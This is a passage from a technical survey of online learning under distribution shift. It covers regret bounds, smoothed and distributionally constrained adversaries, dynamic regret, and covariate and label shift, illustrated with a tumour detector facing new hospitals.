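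A more direct objection is that combinations of the given domains contain only the kinds of examples found in those domains. If none of the listed hospitals uses a certain stain, slides with that stain have probability zero under any weights, positive or negative. With E domains, the adversary can also move in at most E − 1 independent directions, however complicated the images are. The extrapolation set therefore leaves out many plausible hospitals, and it also includes impossible ones.

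Krueger and colleagues have a reasonable argument for going beyond mixtures. In a space with many dimensions, most of a solid shape's volume is close to its boundary, so a new point will usually fall outside the region spanned by earlier ones. They expect the same of domains that vary in many ways. This supports allowing some kind of extrapolation, and the coloured digits are an example where negative weights describe a real shift.

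One alternative is a divergence ball, the set of all distributions within some distance of a given one. Balls based on f-divergences, which compare the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same examples, let the frequency of each example change separately. Balls based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, also allow slightly altered images that never occurred in training.

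Every member of a ball is a probability distribution, so the convexity argument applies. If the loss is strongly convex on every example and has bounded slopes, ERM has logarithmic regret. If the set also contains the mixtures of two domains with different best predictors, the lower bound from the mixture game also applies, so no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly. Under these assumptions, ERM's rate remains optimal when reweighting is replaced with a more realistic set. The replacement can change the constants, and it may matter more for losses without curvature.

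Causal models restrict the adversary differently. In the version Krueger and colleagues use, the adversary may set the inputs to arbitrary values but can't change the mechanism that produces the label from its causes. They prove that equal risks can then identify this mechanism. Suppose the label is a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and the learner uses a different coefficient for input j. If an intervention fixes that input at x, the learner's mean squared error is a quadratic function of x whose leading coefficient is the square of the error in the learner's coefficient. Unless that error is zero, the risk can take the same value at no more than two settings of x, so equal risk at three settings means the learner's coefficient is correct. The proof applies this argument first to a wrongly weighted input that does not affect any other wrongly weighted input.

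The theorem requires three such interventions on every input, and the inputs must include all direct causes of the label. Rosenfeld and colleagues object that many causal guarantees assume someone has measured the relevant variables. With a pathology slide, the learner receives pixels, which depend on the tissue and the staining in complicated ways.

In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) later proposed a game in which the adversary can make any change in directions where the training domains already vary, but only limited changes in new directions. Unlike reweighting, this allows some movement towards things that no training domain contains. Their method takes features from a trained network and transforms them separately for each domain to have zero mean, unit variance and no correlations. It then fits one linear predictor, constrained so that a domain's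 mean does not affect the output.

For linear regression with squared loss, this rescaling would also give every domain's risk the same curvature in every direction, so combinations of the risks would stay strongly convex for any α. But the learner does not know the right rescaling for a new domain and has to estimate it from the training domains. The researchers prove that the resulting predictor minimizes the worst-case risk over their set if that estimate is close enough. The guarantee is for a single round, and they suggest studying regret over a sequence of test domains next.

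## Which limits on the adversary let a classifier learn?

The regret bounds so far apply to losses that change gradually with the learner's parameters, and they assume that the learner sees each round's whole risk function. A deployed classifier often faces harder conditions, because its loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise (0-1 loss), and each round may reveal only one labelled example.

### ERM with two classifiers

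*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives a simple case where ERM fails under 0-1 loss. The learner has two classifiers, one that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1. The labels alternate, starting with 1, and ERM outputs 0 when the classifiers are tied.

Before every odd round, the fixed classifiers "always 0" and "always 1" are tied, so ERM outputs 0 and the label is 1. Before every even round, "always 1" is ahead by one, so ERM outputs 1 and the label is 0. After 100 rounds, ERM has made 100 mistakes and each fixed classifier has made 50, so ERM's regret is 50. In a longer game, its regret is still half the number of rounds.

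In the mixture game, ERM's regret was only 3.55 over 100 rounds of alternating A and B, because squared loss is strongly convex. The 0-1 loss is not, even if the learner can choose any probability b of outputting 1. Its expected loss is then b when the label is 0 and 1 − b when the label is 1. Both are linear in b, so ERM can jump between b = 0 and b = 1, as it did with the linear losses in the extrapolation game.

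Exponential weights avoids these jumps. It picks each classifier with probability proportional to exp(−η × its mistakes so far), so a lead of one mistake changes the odds only slightly when η is small. With η = 0.2, the learner errs with probability 0.5 in odd rounds and 0.55 in even rounds, and its expected regret after 100 rounds is 2.5. For N classifiers and a suitable η, Foster and Rakhlin bound the expected regret over T rounds by order √(T log N) on any sequence. As with follow-the-perturbed-leader, the adversary must not see the current draw.

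This bound is useless when N is infinite, as it is for most classes of interest. The learner may then need limits on the adversary.

### Threshold classifiers and the halving adversary

A threshold classifier labels an input x between 0 and 1 as 1 if x ≤ θ, and as 0 otherwise. For example, a detector might flag every patch whose brightness is at most θ. The VC dimension of this class, the largest number of inputs that it can label in every possible way, is 1. Any single input can get either label, but no threshold labels the smaller of two inputs 0 and the larger 1. Thresholds can label ten distinct inputs in only 11 of the 1,024 possible ways.

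Suppose the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, and an input has label 1 exactly when it is at most some unknown θ. The learner can output 1 for inputs up to the largest one it has seen with label 1. It then makes a mistake in round t only if the new input is the largest so far that is at most θ. This happens with probability at most 1/t, because all orders of the inputs are equally likely. The expected number of mistakes over T rounds is therefore at most 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/T, which is about 5.2 for 100 rounds and 9.8 for 10,000.

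An adversary that chooses the inputs can force far higher regret. It plays 1/2 first and flips a coin for the label. If the label is 1, θ is at least 1/2 and the next input is 3/4. If the label is 0, the next input is 1/4. Each round halves the interval that can contain θ but never empties it, so some threshold fits every label. The learner is wrong half the time on average, so its expected regret is T/2. The coin flips don't depend on the learner, so an oblivious adversary can make them all before the game starts.

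The Littlestone dimension measures how many rounds an adversary can choose inputs for which either label still fits some classifier in the class. It is the greatest depth of a binary tree, with an input at each node and a branch for each label, in which every path from top to bottom fits some classifier. It is infinite for thresholds on the real line. For a finite class of N classifiers it is at most log2 N, so a million thresholds allow at most 19 such rounds. If the adversary may choose any inputs, sublinear regret is possible exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite, whereas a finite VC dimension is enough when all inputs come from one distribution.

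Few useful classes have a finite Littlestone dimension. But the halving adversary needs every input in a domain to be identical, and it must choose those inputs with extreme precision, because the interval it halves is narrower than 10^−15 after 50 rounds. Real hospitals are unlikely to supply such inputs.

### Smoothed online learning

Smoothed online learning excludes domains that are too concentrated. It fixes a base distribution μ_0 and a number σ between 0 and 1, and lets the adversary play a distribution μ only if

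μ(S) ≤ μ_0(S) / σ for every set S of inputs.

With σ = 1 the adversary can play only μ_0, and smaller values of σ let it concentrate its probability more. If μ_0 is uniform and σ = 0.01, the adversary can put all its probability on an interval of length 0.01, but at most 1% on an interval of length 0.0001. So once the learner has narrowed θ down to a short enough interval, the adversary can no longer put much probability on points the learner might misclassify.

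Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, prove that some learner has expected regret of order at most

√(Td ln(T / (dσ))) + d ln(T / (dσ)),

up to logarithmic factors, for any class with VC dimension d. This holds even if the adversary picks each distribution after seeing the earlier inputs and the learner's earlier choices. They also construct classes for which no learner beats order √(Td log(1 / (dσ))). For d = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the upper bound is 386 with σ = 0.01 and 448 with σ = 0.0001, ignoring constants and the extra logarithms. A hundredfold increase in concentration adds only 16%.

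Adaptive adversaries were harder to handle because they can make inputs in different rounds depend on one another. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020), gave a bound in terms of the VC dimension only for non-adaptive adversaries. Its bound for adaptive adversaries used the bracketing number, another measure of richness that can be infinite even when the VC dimension is small.

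The 2021 proof compares the adversary's inputs with independent uniform draws. Suppose we draw an input uniformly and accept it with probability σ times the density of the adversary's distribution at that point. An accepted input has exactly the adversary's distribution, and each draw has probability σ of acceptance. With σ = 0.1 and 100 draws per round, the chance of accepting none is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. Over 100 rounds, the probability that all the adversary's inputs lie among the 10,000 uniform draws is therefore at least 99.7%, however the adversary reacts.

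The learner can now run exponential weights on 10,000 evenly spaced thresholds. Any other threshold classifies points differently from the nearest listed one only in the gap between them, which has length at most 1/10,000. Such a gap contains about one of the uniform draws on average, so using a finite list adds few mistakes.

These learners usually need to know μ_0. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) reports that later work recovers essentially the same results without that knowledge, but the guarantees do seem to be weaker when σ is small. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (2024) notes in its proofs that its regret bounds become trivial once σ is as small as about 1/T, while the bound above is only 448 at σ = 1/T for 10,000 rounds.

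Computational efficiency is a separate problem. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Smoothed Online Learning for Generalized Linear Functions* (2022) reports that the original 2011 proof for linear classifiers gave no algorithm and that the first VC-based learners were inefficient. Later learners run efficiently if they can call a subroutine that solves the optimization problem.

### Mixtures of domains are smooth

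Every mixture of a finite list of domains satisfies the smoothness condition. If μ_0 is the equal mixture of E domains, no mixture of them can make a set of inputs more than E times as likely as μ_0 does, so the condition holds with σ = 1/E. A classifier with finite VC dimension can therefore have sublinear regret when the adversary plays mixtures, and the regret bound depends on the number of domains only through a logarithm.

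The same argument covers extrapolation, as long as the adversary's combination is a valid probability distribution. If no weight exceeds w, the combination makes no set more than wE times as likely as μ_0 does. The test domain in the coloured-digits experiment had weights of 8 and −7 on two training domains, so σ = 1/16 is enough. Setting σ = 1/2 covers mixtures of the two domains, and lowering it to 1/16 adds only about 2.1 to the logarithm.

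### The game with a restricted class of distributions

Smoothness is sufficient for learning, but it is not necessary. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, ask exactly which restrictions work. Their game has a class F of classifiers and a class U of input distributions. Each round goes as follows:

1. The adversary picks a distribution from U and a rule for labelling inputs.
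2. Nature draws one input from that distribution.
3. The learner sees the input and predicts its label.
4. The learner sees the true label and loses 1 if it was wrong.

The adversary can play the halving strategy if U contains every distribution, but if U contains only one, the inputs are ordinary random data. The pair (F, U) is learnable if some learner's worst-case per-round regret tends to zero.

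U restricts only the inputs, and the adversary can label them as it likes. In the mixture game, each domain had its own labels. Positive results here therefore also apply to domains with fixed labels, but an impossibility proof may rely on labels that no real domain would produce.

Against an oblivious adversary, Blanchard and Kpotufe's baseline is the classifier with the lowest expected loss before the inputs are drawn. Against an adaptive adversary, it is the best classifier for the inputs actually drawn.

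*Expected Worst Case Regret via Stochastic Sequential Covering* (Wu, Heidari and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which choosing the comparison function before or after the draws can greatly affect regret. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, the inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and F contains every function that equals 1 at no more than 100 points. Any function chosen before the draws outputs 0 on all of them with probability 1, so a learner that always predicts 0 has no regret against it. But if the labels are coin flips, some function in F, chosen afterward, matches all 100 labels, while every learner makes 50 mistakes on average.

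### The condition for oblivious adversaries

To force regret, the adversary needs inputs on which plausible classifiers disagree, and U must allow it to play those inputs often enough. Blanchard and Kpotufe express this with a tree. Each node has a distribution, which may be a mixture of members of U, and each of its two branches has a classifier from F. For a chosen ε, the tree must meet two requirements:

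- The classifiers on a node's two branches disagree with probability at least ε under the node's distribution.
- Every classifier further down a branch disagrees with that branch's classifier with probability at most ε/3 under the same distribution.

The ε-dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree. When U contains every distribution, it equals the Littlestone dimension.

If the tree has at least T levels, the adversary can walk down it at random, one node per round, and label each input with the classifier on the branch it takes. The learner cannot tell which branch that is, so it errs with probability at least ε/2 in each round. The classifier at the end of the path errs with probability at most ε/3 in each round, so the learner's expected regret is at least ε/6 per round. The adversary can choose the path beforehand, so this attack doesn't depend on the learner's predictions.

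Blanchard and Kpotufe prove that for any class with finite VC dimension, learning against oblivious adversaries is possible exactly when the ε-dimension is finite for every ε > 0. The condition is the same whether the labels are arbitrary or some classifier in the class fits them all.

When some classifier fits all the labels, the learner works in stages. It builds the deepest tree it can, under slightly weaker requirements, from the classifiers that fit the data so far, and runs exponential weights on the classifiers at the bottom of the tree. When all of these have done badly, it discards the classifiers that don't fit the new data and starts again. The next tree must be shallower, because otherwise one could join the old and new trees under a root that holds the average distribution from the stage just finished, and get a deeper tree than the old one, which was already the deepest possible.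 So the learner needs only finitely many stages.

For classes with infinite VC dimension, a second condition is necessary. For every ε, there must be a limit on how many classifiers it takes to approximate all of F to within ε, and the same limit must hold for every mixture of distributions in U. Blanchard and Kpotufe give a counterexample showing that the two conditions together are not sufficient.

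### The condition for adaptive adversaries

An adaptive adversary can choose its next distribution after seeing the earlier inputs. A round is useful if, with probability at least ε, the data so far don't determine the label of the next input. The adversary can count on k useful rounds if some distribution in U gives probability at least ε to inputs after which it can count on k − 1 more, whichever label they get. We write k(ε) for the largest number of useful rounds it can count on at the start.

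This is easy to calculate for thresholds. Suppose the data confine θ to an interval of length ℓ and U contains only the uniform distribution. One useful round requires ℓ ≥ ε. Two rounds require inputs that each have at least ε of the interval on both sides and that have total probability at least ε, so ℓ ≥ 3ε. In general, k rounds require ℓ ≥ (2^k − 1)ε. A smoothed adversary can concentrate its probability by a factor of 1/σ, so σε replaces ε in these bounds.

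| Distributions the adversary can play | k(0.01) | k(0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform only | 6 | 13 |
| Smoothed, σ = 0.01 | 13 | 19 |
| Any | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Blanchard and Kpotufe prove that learning against adaptive adversaries is possible exactly when k(ε) is finite for every ε > 0. The result needs no assumption about the VC dimension. If some classifier in F fits all the labels, the learner predicts the label that would leave the adversary more useful rounds, so a mistake usually reduces the number that remain. The expected number of mistakes is at most of order εT + k(ε). For the smoothed adversary in the table, this is about 20 mistakes when T = 10,000 and ε = 0.0001, ignoring constants. With arbitrary labels, the bound is of order εT + √((k(ε) + 1) T log T).

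An adaptive adversary can prevent learning in cases where an oblivious one cannot. Suppose each input is a finite list of numbers, and each classifier has its own secret list and outputs 1 exactly when the secret list begins with the input. The adversary can name any list, and nature appends a uniform random number to it to form the input. An oblivious adversary must name its lists in advance, and a secret list fixed beforehand has no chance of matching the random numbers, so always predicting 0 gives zero regret. An adaptive adversary labels each input with a coin flip, and whenever the label is 1, it names that input as the next list to extend. The last input labelled 1 is then a secret list that fits every label, while the learner errs half the time.

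### Linear classifiers

For thresholds, Blanchard and Kpotufe find that U is learnable exactly when its members cannot concentrate too much on short intervals. This means there must be a single base distribution μ_0 and a single function ρ, with ρ(s) tending to 0 as s does, such that μ(I) ≤ ρ(μ_0(I)) for every μ in U and every interval I. Smoothed learning imposes this bound with ρ(s) = s/σ, but on all sets rather than just intervals.

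Suppose the adversary picks c between 0 and 1/2 and the input is c + u^2/2, where u is uniform on [0, 1]. The density is infinite at c, so this distribution is not σ-smooth relative to the uniform distribution for any σ. But an interval of length s has probability at most √(2s), so thresholds are still learnable.

A linear classifier divides inputs with several features by a flat boundary. Blanchard and Kpotufe prove that U is learnable for linear classifiers exactly when every one-dimensional projection of U is learnable for thresholds. A one-dimensional projection replaces each input's features with a single weighted sum. Equivalently, the limit on intervals must hold for every strip between two parallel boundaries. The condition is the same for oblivious and adaptive adversaries, although the rates may differ. It also applies to polynomial classifiers and to a linear layer trained on top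 of a fixed neural network.

Suppose a tumour detector uses two features, stain intensity and nucleus size. Nucleus size varies from patch to patch, but stain intensity is the same on all of a hospital's slides, and the adversary can set it to any value. Projecting onto stain intensity reduces each hospital to a single point, so the adversary's halving strategy works however much nucleus size varies. The strategy requires the adversary to give every patch from a hospital the same label, whereas ordinary hospitals have patches both with and without tumours. The theorem rules out a guarantee for this U, but a learner might still do well on realistic labels.

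### Learners that do not know U

Blanchard and Kpotufe show that, for linear classifiers and for classes with VC dimension 1, one learner succeeds for every learnable U without knowing which one it faces. This makes the earlier results more useful, since nobody can list the distributions of future hospitals.

When some threshold fits all the labels, the rule from the random-data example is enough. The learner outputs 1 up to the largest input it has seen with label 1. This rule is also a form of ERM, because its threshold makes no mistakes on past data, so ERM's failure with alternating labels does not extend to this case.

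For linear classifiers, the learner finds the region where every classifier that fits the data predicts 0 and the region where every such classifier predicts 1. It then gives a new input the label of the nearer region. With one feature, if the largest input labelled 1 is 0.4 and the smallest labelled 0 is 0.6, the learner switches from 1 to 0 at 0.5. Blanchard and Kpotufe extend the guarantees to arbitrary labels with modified versions of both rules. It is an open question whether such a learner exists for every class of classifiers.

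The best rates are also unknown in general. The upper bounds match known results for smoothed adversaries up to logarithmic factors. But when some classifier fits all the labels, the general lower bound against adaptive adversaries grows only with the logarithm of k(ε), while the upper bound grows with k(ε) itself. Most of the learners are too slow to run because they search over trees or sets of possible data. Blanchard and Kpotufe say these learners may become efficient when the inputs that matter are easy to find, as with linear classifiers. No one has yet found a necessary and sufficient condition for learning against oblivious adversaries when the VC dimension is infinite.

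Curved losses can restore much slower regret growth in this setting. Wu and colleagues study inputs drawn independently from an unknown distribution, with labels chosen by an adversary. The learner's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. It competes with predictors that assign one probability where a classifier outputs 1 and another where it outputs 0. If the classifiers have VC dimension d, regret over T rounds is at most of order d(log T)^2, compared with an earlier bound of order √(dT).

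Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective*, restrict the whole input sequence. Nature picks a random process from a known class and draws all the inputs from it, but the labels can still be adversarial. A class of processes can rule out implausible sequences of inputs as well as implausible distributions in a single round. For instance, it could allow a hospital's scanner to drift slowly but not to alternate between two extremes.

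## What if no single predictor suits the whole sequence?

So far, the learner has competed with one fixed predictor, which is a weak benchmark when the domains change permanently. Suppose A arrives for 50 rounds and then B arrives for 50. The best fixed prediction is 0, which loses 50 in total. ERM loses 0.5 in the first round and nothing in the next 49, but once B arrives its prediction only drifts from 1 towards 0, and it loses about 50.8 more. Its regret is only about 1.3, because its total loss is about 51.3.

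A predictor that outputs 1 for the first 50 rounds and −1 for the rest has zero loss. Even a crude learner that starts at 0 and then copies the previous domain's best predictor has a total loss of only 2.5, of which 2 comes from the first round after the switch.

If A and B alternate, the copying learner is always one round behind. Its total loss over 100 rounds is 198.5, compared with 50 for the best fixed prediction.

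### Dynamic regret

Dynamic regret compares the learner with a sequence of predictors u_1, ..., u_T that may change between rounds:

[f_1(b_1) + ... + f_T(b_T)] − [f_1(u_1) + ... + f_T(u_T)].

If the comparison predictor u_t is the same in every round, dynamic regret is ordinary regret. *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two versions of dynamic regret. In the worst-case version, u_t is the best predictor for round t alone. In the universal version, the regret bound must hold for every comparison sequence at once, and it grows with how much the sequence changes from round to round.

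No learner can keep dynamic regret sublinear on every sequence. Suppose a fair coin picks A or B in each round. Any prediction then has an expected loss of at least 1/2, while the comparison sequence that matches every flip has zero loss, so the learner's expected dynamic regret is at least T/2. A useful bound must therefore depend on how much the comparison sequence or the sequence of domains changes.

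The simplest measure of change is the number of switches. Path length, P, adds up the distances |u_t − u_{t−1}|, and squared path length adds up their squares. Function variation adds up the largest change in any one prediction's risk between consecutive rounds. In the two-domain example, it equals the path length of the best predictions for each round.

The table applies these measures to the best predictions for each round. The last three columns leave out unavoidable risk, so they also give dynamic regret against those predictions.

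| 100 rounds | Switches | Path length | Squared path length | Best fixed prediction | ERM | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of A, then 50 of B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 50 | 51.3 | 2.5 |
| Mean label rises steadily from −1 to 1 | 99 | 2 | 0.04 | 17.0 | 17.8 | 0.5 |
| A and B alternate | 99 | 198 | 396 | 50 | 53.6 | 198.5 |

In this example, the copying learner's dynamic regret is half the squared path length, plus at most 1/2 for the first round. *An Equivalence Between Static and Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2024) notes that squared path length can be much smaller than path length, as it is for the steady rise.

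### Bounds that grow with the amount of change

For convex losses with bounded slopes, Zhao and colleagues report that online gradient descent with step size η has universal dynamic regret of order

(1 + P) / η + ηT.

A learner with small steps is slow to follow a moving target, and one with large steps overreacts to each round. For T rounds and a path length of P, the best step size gives a bound of order √(T(1 + P)), which no learner can improve in general. But that step size depends on P, which the learner doesn't know. The usual choice, proportional to 1/√T, gives a bound of order √T × (1 + P). With 10,000 rounds and a path length of 99, these bounds are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants, and the second is useless. Later algorithms reach the better rate without knowing P by running several copies of gradient descent with different step sizes and giving more weight to the copies that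 have done well.

Zhao and colleagues improve the bound for easy sequences when the losses are smooth. They replace T in the bound with 1 + P plus the smaller of two quantities: the comparison sequence's total loss and the total squared change in the slopes of the losses. In the example with a single switch from A to B, the comparison sequence that switches once has a path length of 2 and no loss. The new bound is then 3, ignoring constants, however long the game lasts, whereas the earlier bound grows as √(3T).

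Strongly convex losses allow a lower rate. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Switching to Dynamic Regret*, prove a bound of order

T^(1/3) × P^(2/3),

up to logarithmic factors, which matches the best possible rate. Unlike earlier bounds of this kind, it does not grow with the number of parameters. It applies to the mixture game of Rosenfeld and colleagues if the slopes are bounded.

The proof starts from a learner with low switching regret, which means low regret against a predictor that changes a few times at unknown moments. With strongly convex losses, each change adds about (log T)^2 to this learner's regret. To handle a predictor that drifts, Wang and colleagues replace it, in the proof only, with one that stays still and occasionally jumps. If the jumps have size ε, the replacement needs about P/ε of them. Staying within ε of the original can add up to order ε to the loss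 in each round, and balancing P/ε against the total, Tε, gives only a √(TP) bound.

Random jumps give a better bound. In one dimension, for example, one can round the drifting predictor to the middle of its cell on a grid with spacing ε and a random offset. The rounding error is zero on average, so it has no first-order effect on the expected loss and adds only order ε^2 per round. Balancing P/ε against Tε^2 gives the better rate. With 10,000 rounds and a path length of 2, the bound falls from 141 to 34, ignoring constants and logarithms.

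### How much of the past to keep

In the two-domain example, the copying learner's dynamic regret against the best prediction for each round is at most P + 1/2. This seems to beat the bounds above, but the learner needs each round's exact risk function. Suppose instead that it receives only one label per round, while the mean label rises steadily from −1 to 1 over 10,000 rounds.

| Prediction | Expected total excess risk |
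|---|---|
| The last label | About 3,330 |
| Average of all past labels (ERM) | About 1,670 |
| Average of the last 300 labels | About 16 |

The last label is up to date but very noisy. Averaging it with older labels reduces the noise but introduces lag, and the average of all past labels is far out of date. Over the whole game, a window of w labels adds error proportional to T/w from noise and w^2 P^2 / T from lag. Choosing w to balance the two gives T^(1/3) × P^(2/3) again.

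Zhao and colleagues warn against always comparing the learner with the best predictor for each round. If every round draws a small sample from the same unchanging distribution, the best predictor changes only because of sampling noise, and a learner that tries to track it overfits.

The right window depends on how fast the data changes, and that rate may vary. A common solution is to run several learners that started at different times and combine them according to their recent performance. *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (2025) does this for any online classifier by merging the predictions of earlier copies. It limits how many copies the system has to keep and reports consistent improvements on several real datasets.

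### When the learner cannot update freely

A hospital group may have to revalidate its tumour detector after every change, which limits how often and how much the detector can change. Patel (2026), in *When Is Tracking Affordable?*, sets a fixed limit on the total distance the learner's predictor can move. The adversary's target alternates between the two ends of an interval, staying at each end for a block of rounds. The loss is proportional to the predictor's distance from the target. The learner knows the whole sequence in advance, so its only difficulty is the limit on movement.

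Patel proves that dynamic regret grows in proportion to T if the budget is below some constant fraction of the target's path length. It can be sublinear if the path length grows more slowly than T and the budget is much larger than the path length plus the width of the interval.

The proof does not determine the constant. In a numerical test with 240 rounds, the lowest achievable regret was 36% of the largest possible regret when the budget was a quarter of the path length, and 24% when it was half. It reached zero only when the budget equalled the path length. In another test, the path length was √T and the budget was a quarter of that. As T grew from 250 to 8,000, the learner's regret stayed near 50% of the maximum, while the regret of a learner with no budget fell from 6% to 1.1%.

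### A limited number of input distributions

Path length counts every return to an old domain as a new change. *Online Learning in Dynamically Changing Environments* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2023) instead limits the number of different input distributions to K. The distributions can be anything, and the adversary can switch between them in every round. If a detector receives slides alternately from two scanners, K is 2 however long the game lasts.

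In each round, the learner sees an input, predicts the probability that its label is 1, and then sees the true label. It does not know the K distributions or which one produced the input. The labels can be adversarial. For a class with VC dimension d, Wu and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most of order

√(K T d log T),

provided K^3 × d is somewhat smaller than T. They also construct classes for which every learner's regret is at least of order √(KTd). With five distributions, a VC dimension of 10 and a million rounds, the upper bound is about 0.026 per round, ignoring constants.

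The baseline is still one fixed classifier, so this is not a bound on dynamic regret. It helps when one classifier stays good as the inputs change, but not with A and B, where any fixed classifier is wrong on one of the two.

Earlier methods divided the game into periods, each twice as long as the last. At the start of each period, they grouped the classifiers that agreed on all inputs so far and kept one from each group. Wu and colleagues show how this fails with two inputs and two classifiers. Both classifiers label the first input 1, but they disagree on the second. If only the first input appears until the final period, the learner keeps just one classifier. The second input then appears for the rest of the game, with the label the discarded classifier would have given, and the learner is wrong in about half of the T rounds. They also show that no schedule fixed in advance can guarantee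 regret below order T^(2/3).

Their algorithm lets the data decide when to start a new period:

1. Group the classifiers that agree on all inputs so far and keep one from each group.
2. Predict with exponential weights on the classifiers kept.
3. Count how often each discarded classifier disagrees with the one that represents its group.
4. When the highest count exceeds a threshold N, start again from step 1.

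In the example with two classifiers, the learner notices the disagreement after N rounds and brings the discarded classifier back. In general, the regret in each period is at most about N plus the regret of exponential weights. Wu and colleagues prove that with N = √(T d log T / K), the number of periods is very likely to be at most of order K, which gives the bound above.

In the mixture game, each mixture with new weights counts as a new distribution, so K could be as large as T. The smoothness argument for mixtures avoids this and makes regret depend only logarithmically on the number of domains, but the learner must know the equal mixture of the domains. Wu and colleagues show that without this knowledge the factor √K is unavoidable in general, even if the adversary never mixes the distributions. For losses such as the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label,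 their bound is much smaller, of order K d (log T)^3 up to a small extra factor.

### Changing inputs without test labels

The learners above all see some label or risk after each prediction, but a new hospital may send thousands of slides long before anyone labels them. In the two-domain example, which has no inputs, a learner without labels cannot tell whether it is in A or B, even if the domain never changes. To learn from unlabelled inputs, a learner needs some assumption that connects them to the labels.

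One such assumption is covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs may change but the probability of each label given the input does not. The best predictor can still change if the allowed predictors are too simple. For example, suppose y is always x^2 and the learner must predict bx. The best b is 1 if every input is 1, and 2 if every input is 2.

*Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers a learner that starts with N_0 labelled examples from an initial distribution and then receives as few as one unlabelled input per round. The learner's score is its average excess risk relative to the best predictor for each round, which is dynamic regret divided by T.

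Their method reweights the initial labelled data to resemble the current inputs. If a certain stain appears in 10% of the initial slides and 30% of the current ones, each initial slide with that stain counts three times. The weight is the density ratio, which is an input's current probability density divided by its initial density. The learner can estimate it by training a logistic regression to distinguish current inputs from initial ones. If current and initial inputs are equally common and an input has a 75% chance of being current, its density ratio is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3.

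A single new input gives a poor estimate, and old inputs may come from a different distribution. Zhang and colleagues therefore run estimators over periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. A second algorithm weights them by past performance, and only about log T are active at a time.

Let V be the total change in the input density, summed over rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that the density-ratio estimator has dynamic regret of order T^(1/3) × V^(2/3) + T/N_0, up to logarithms and with high probability. The average error in the weights is at most of the order of the square root of this regret per round, which leads to an average excess risk of order

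1/√N_0 + (V/T)^(1/3)

when V is not very small. With 10,000 labelled examples, 10,000 rounds and V = 10, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. More labelled data would shrink only the first.

The bound assumes that the logistic model can represent the true density ratio and that this ratio never exceeds a fixed limit. A stain absent from the initial data violates the second assumption.

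In the experiments, the inputs came from a mixture of two distributions whose proportions changed over 10,000 rounds. Each round had five unlabelled inputs. One task combined two datasets of digit images, MNIST and SVHN. The table gives average error rates in percent.

| Change in the mixture | Initial model, never updated | Ratio estimated from all past inputs | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
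| Slow and linear | 8.19 | 6.65 | 5.93 |
| Regular switches | 11.28 | 13.68 | 9.54 |
| Sine wave | 9.98 | 15.38 | 7.74 |
| Random switches | 11.33 | 13.42 | 10.31 |

Using all past inputs helped under slow change but was worse than never updating in the other three cases. Across four datasets and four patterns of change, Zhang and colleagues' method beat the version that used all past inputs in 15 of the 16 combinations. Some gaps were small, though. On a diabetes dataset, the two differed by 1 to 3.5 points, with standard deviations of about 4 to 7 points.

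The theory gives a weaker guarantee when change is fast. The regular switches came about every √T rounds, so V grew as √T and the bound fell only as T^(−1/6). Halving the bound would take 64 times as many rounds.

*Non-stationary Domain Generalization* (Pham, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) considers a harder problem in which the learner gets no data from later domains and must infer the pattern of change from the order of the training domains.

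### Changing class proportions without test labels

Label shift makes the opposite assumption, that class proportions may change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. For instance, a hospital that treats sicker patients might have more tumour patches, although its tumours look the same as those at other hospitals.

The learner can then estimate the proportions from its own outputs. Suppose the initial labelled data show that a detector flags 90% of tumour patches and 20% of healthy ones. If it flags 55% of a new hospital's patches, the share q of tumour patches satisfies

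0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.55,

so q is 0.5. With one unlabelled patch, the same calculation gives 1.14 if the detector flags it and −0.29 if it does not. Neither is a possible proportion, but the estimate is correct on average, and averaging over many patches makes it accurate. Its variance here is 0.51, while the variance of a true label, coded as 0 or 1, is 0.25. So the learner needs about twice as many unlabelled patches as labelled ones for the same accuracy. A worse detector would need more, and one that flags both classes equally often would reveal nothing.

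Zhang and colleagues credit Ruihan Wu and colleagues (2021) with the first workable online method for label shift, and Bai and colleagues (2022) with the first to have a dynamic regret guarantee. Bai and colleagues' method uses estimates that are correct on average, as above, and combines learners to handle an unknown rate of change. Its average excess risk falls at the same (V/T)^(1/3) rate, with a slightly different definition of V. Baby and colleagues (2023) estimate the class proportions separately from training the predictor, so their method works with many kinds of model. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) reduces the computation for each update so that it depends only on the number of classes, and tests the estimates on the image datasets CIFAR100 and ImageNet.

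These guarantees do not extend to a hospital where both the stain and the share of tumours change. Test-time adaptation, which updates a trained network on unlabelled test data, must often handle such combined shifts. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) allows inputs and labels to change together, but assumes that the learner has a proxy loss it can compute without labels. Near the initial model, moving downhill on the proxy loss must also reduce the true loss, up to some error.

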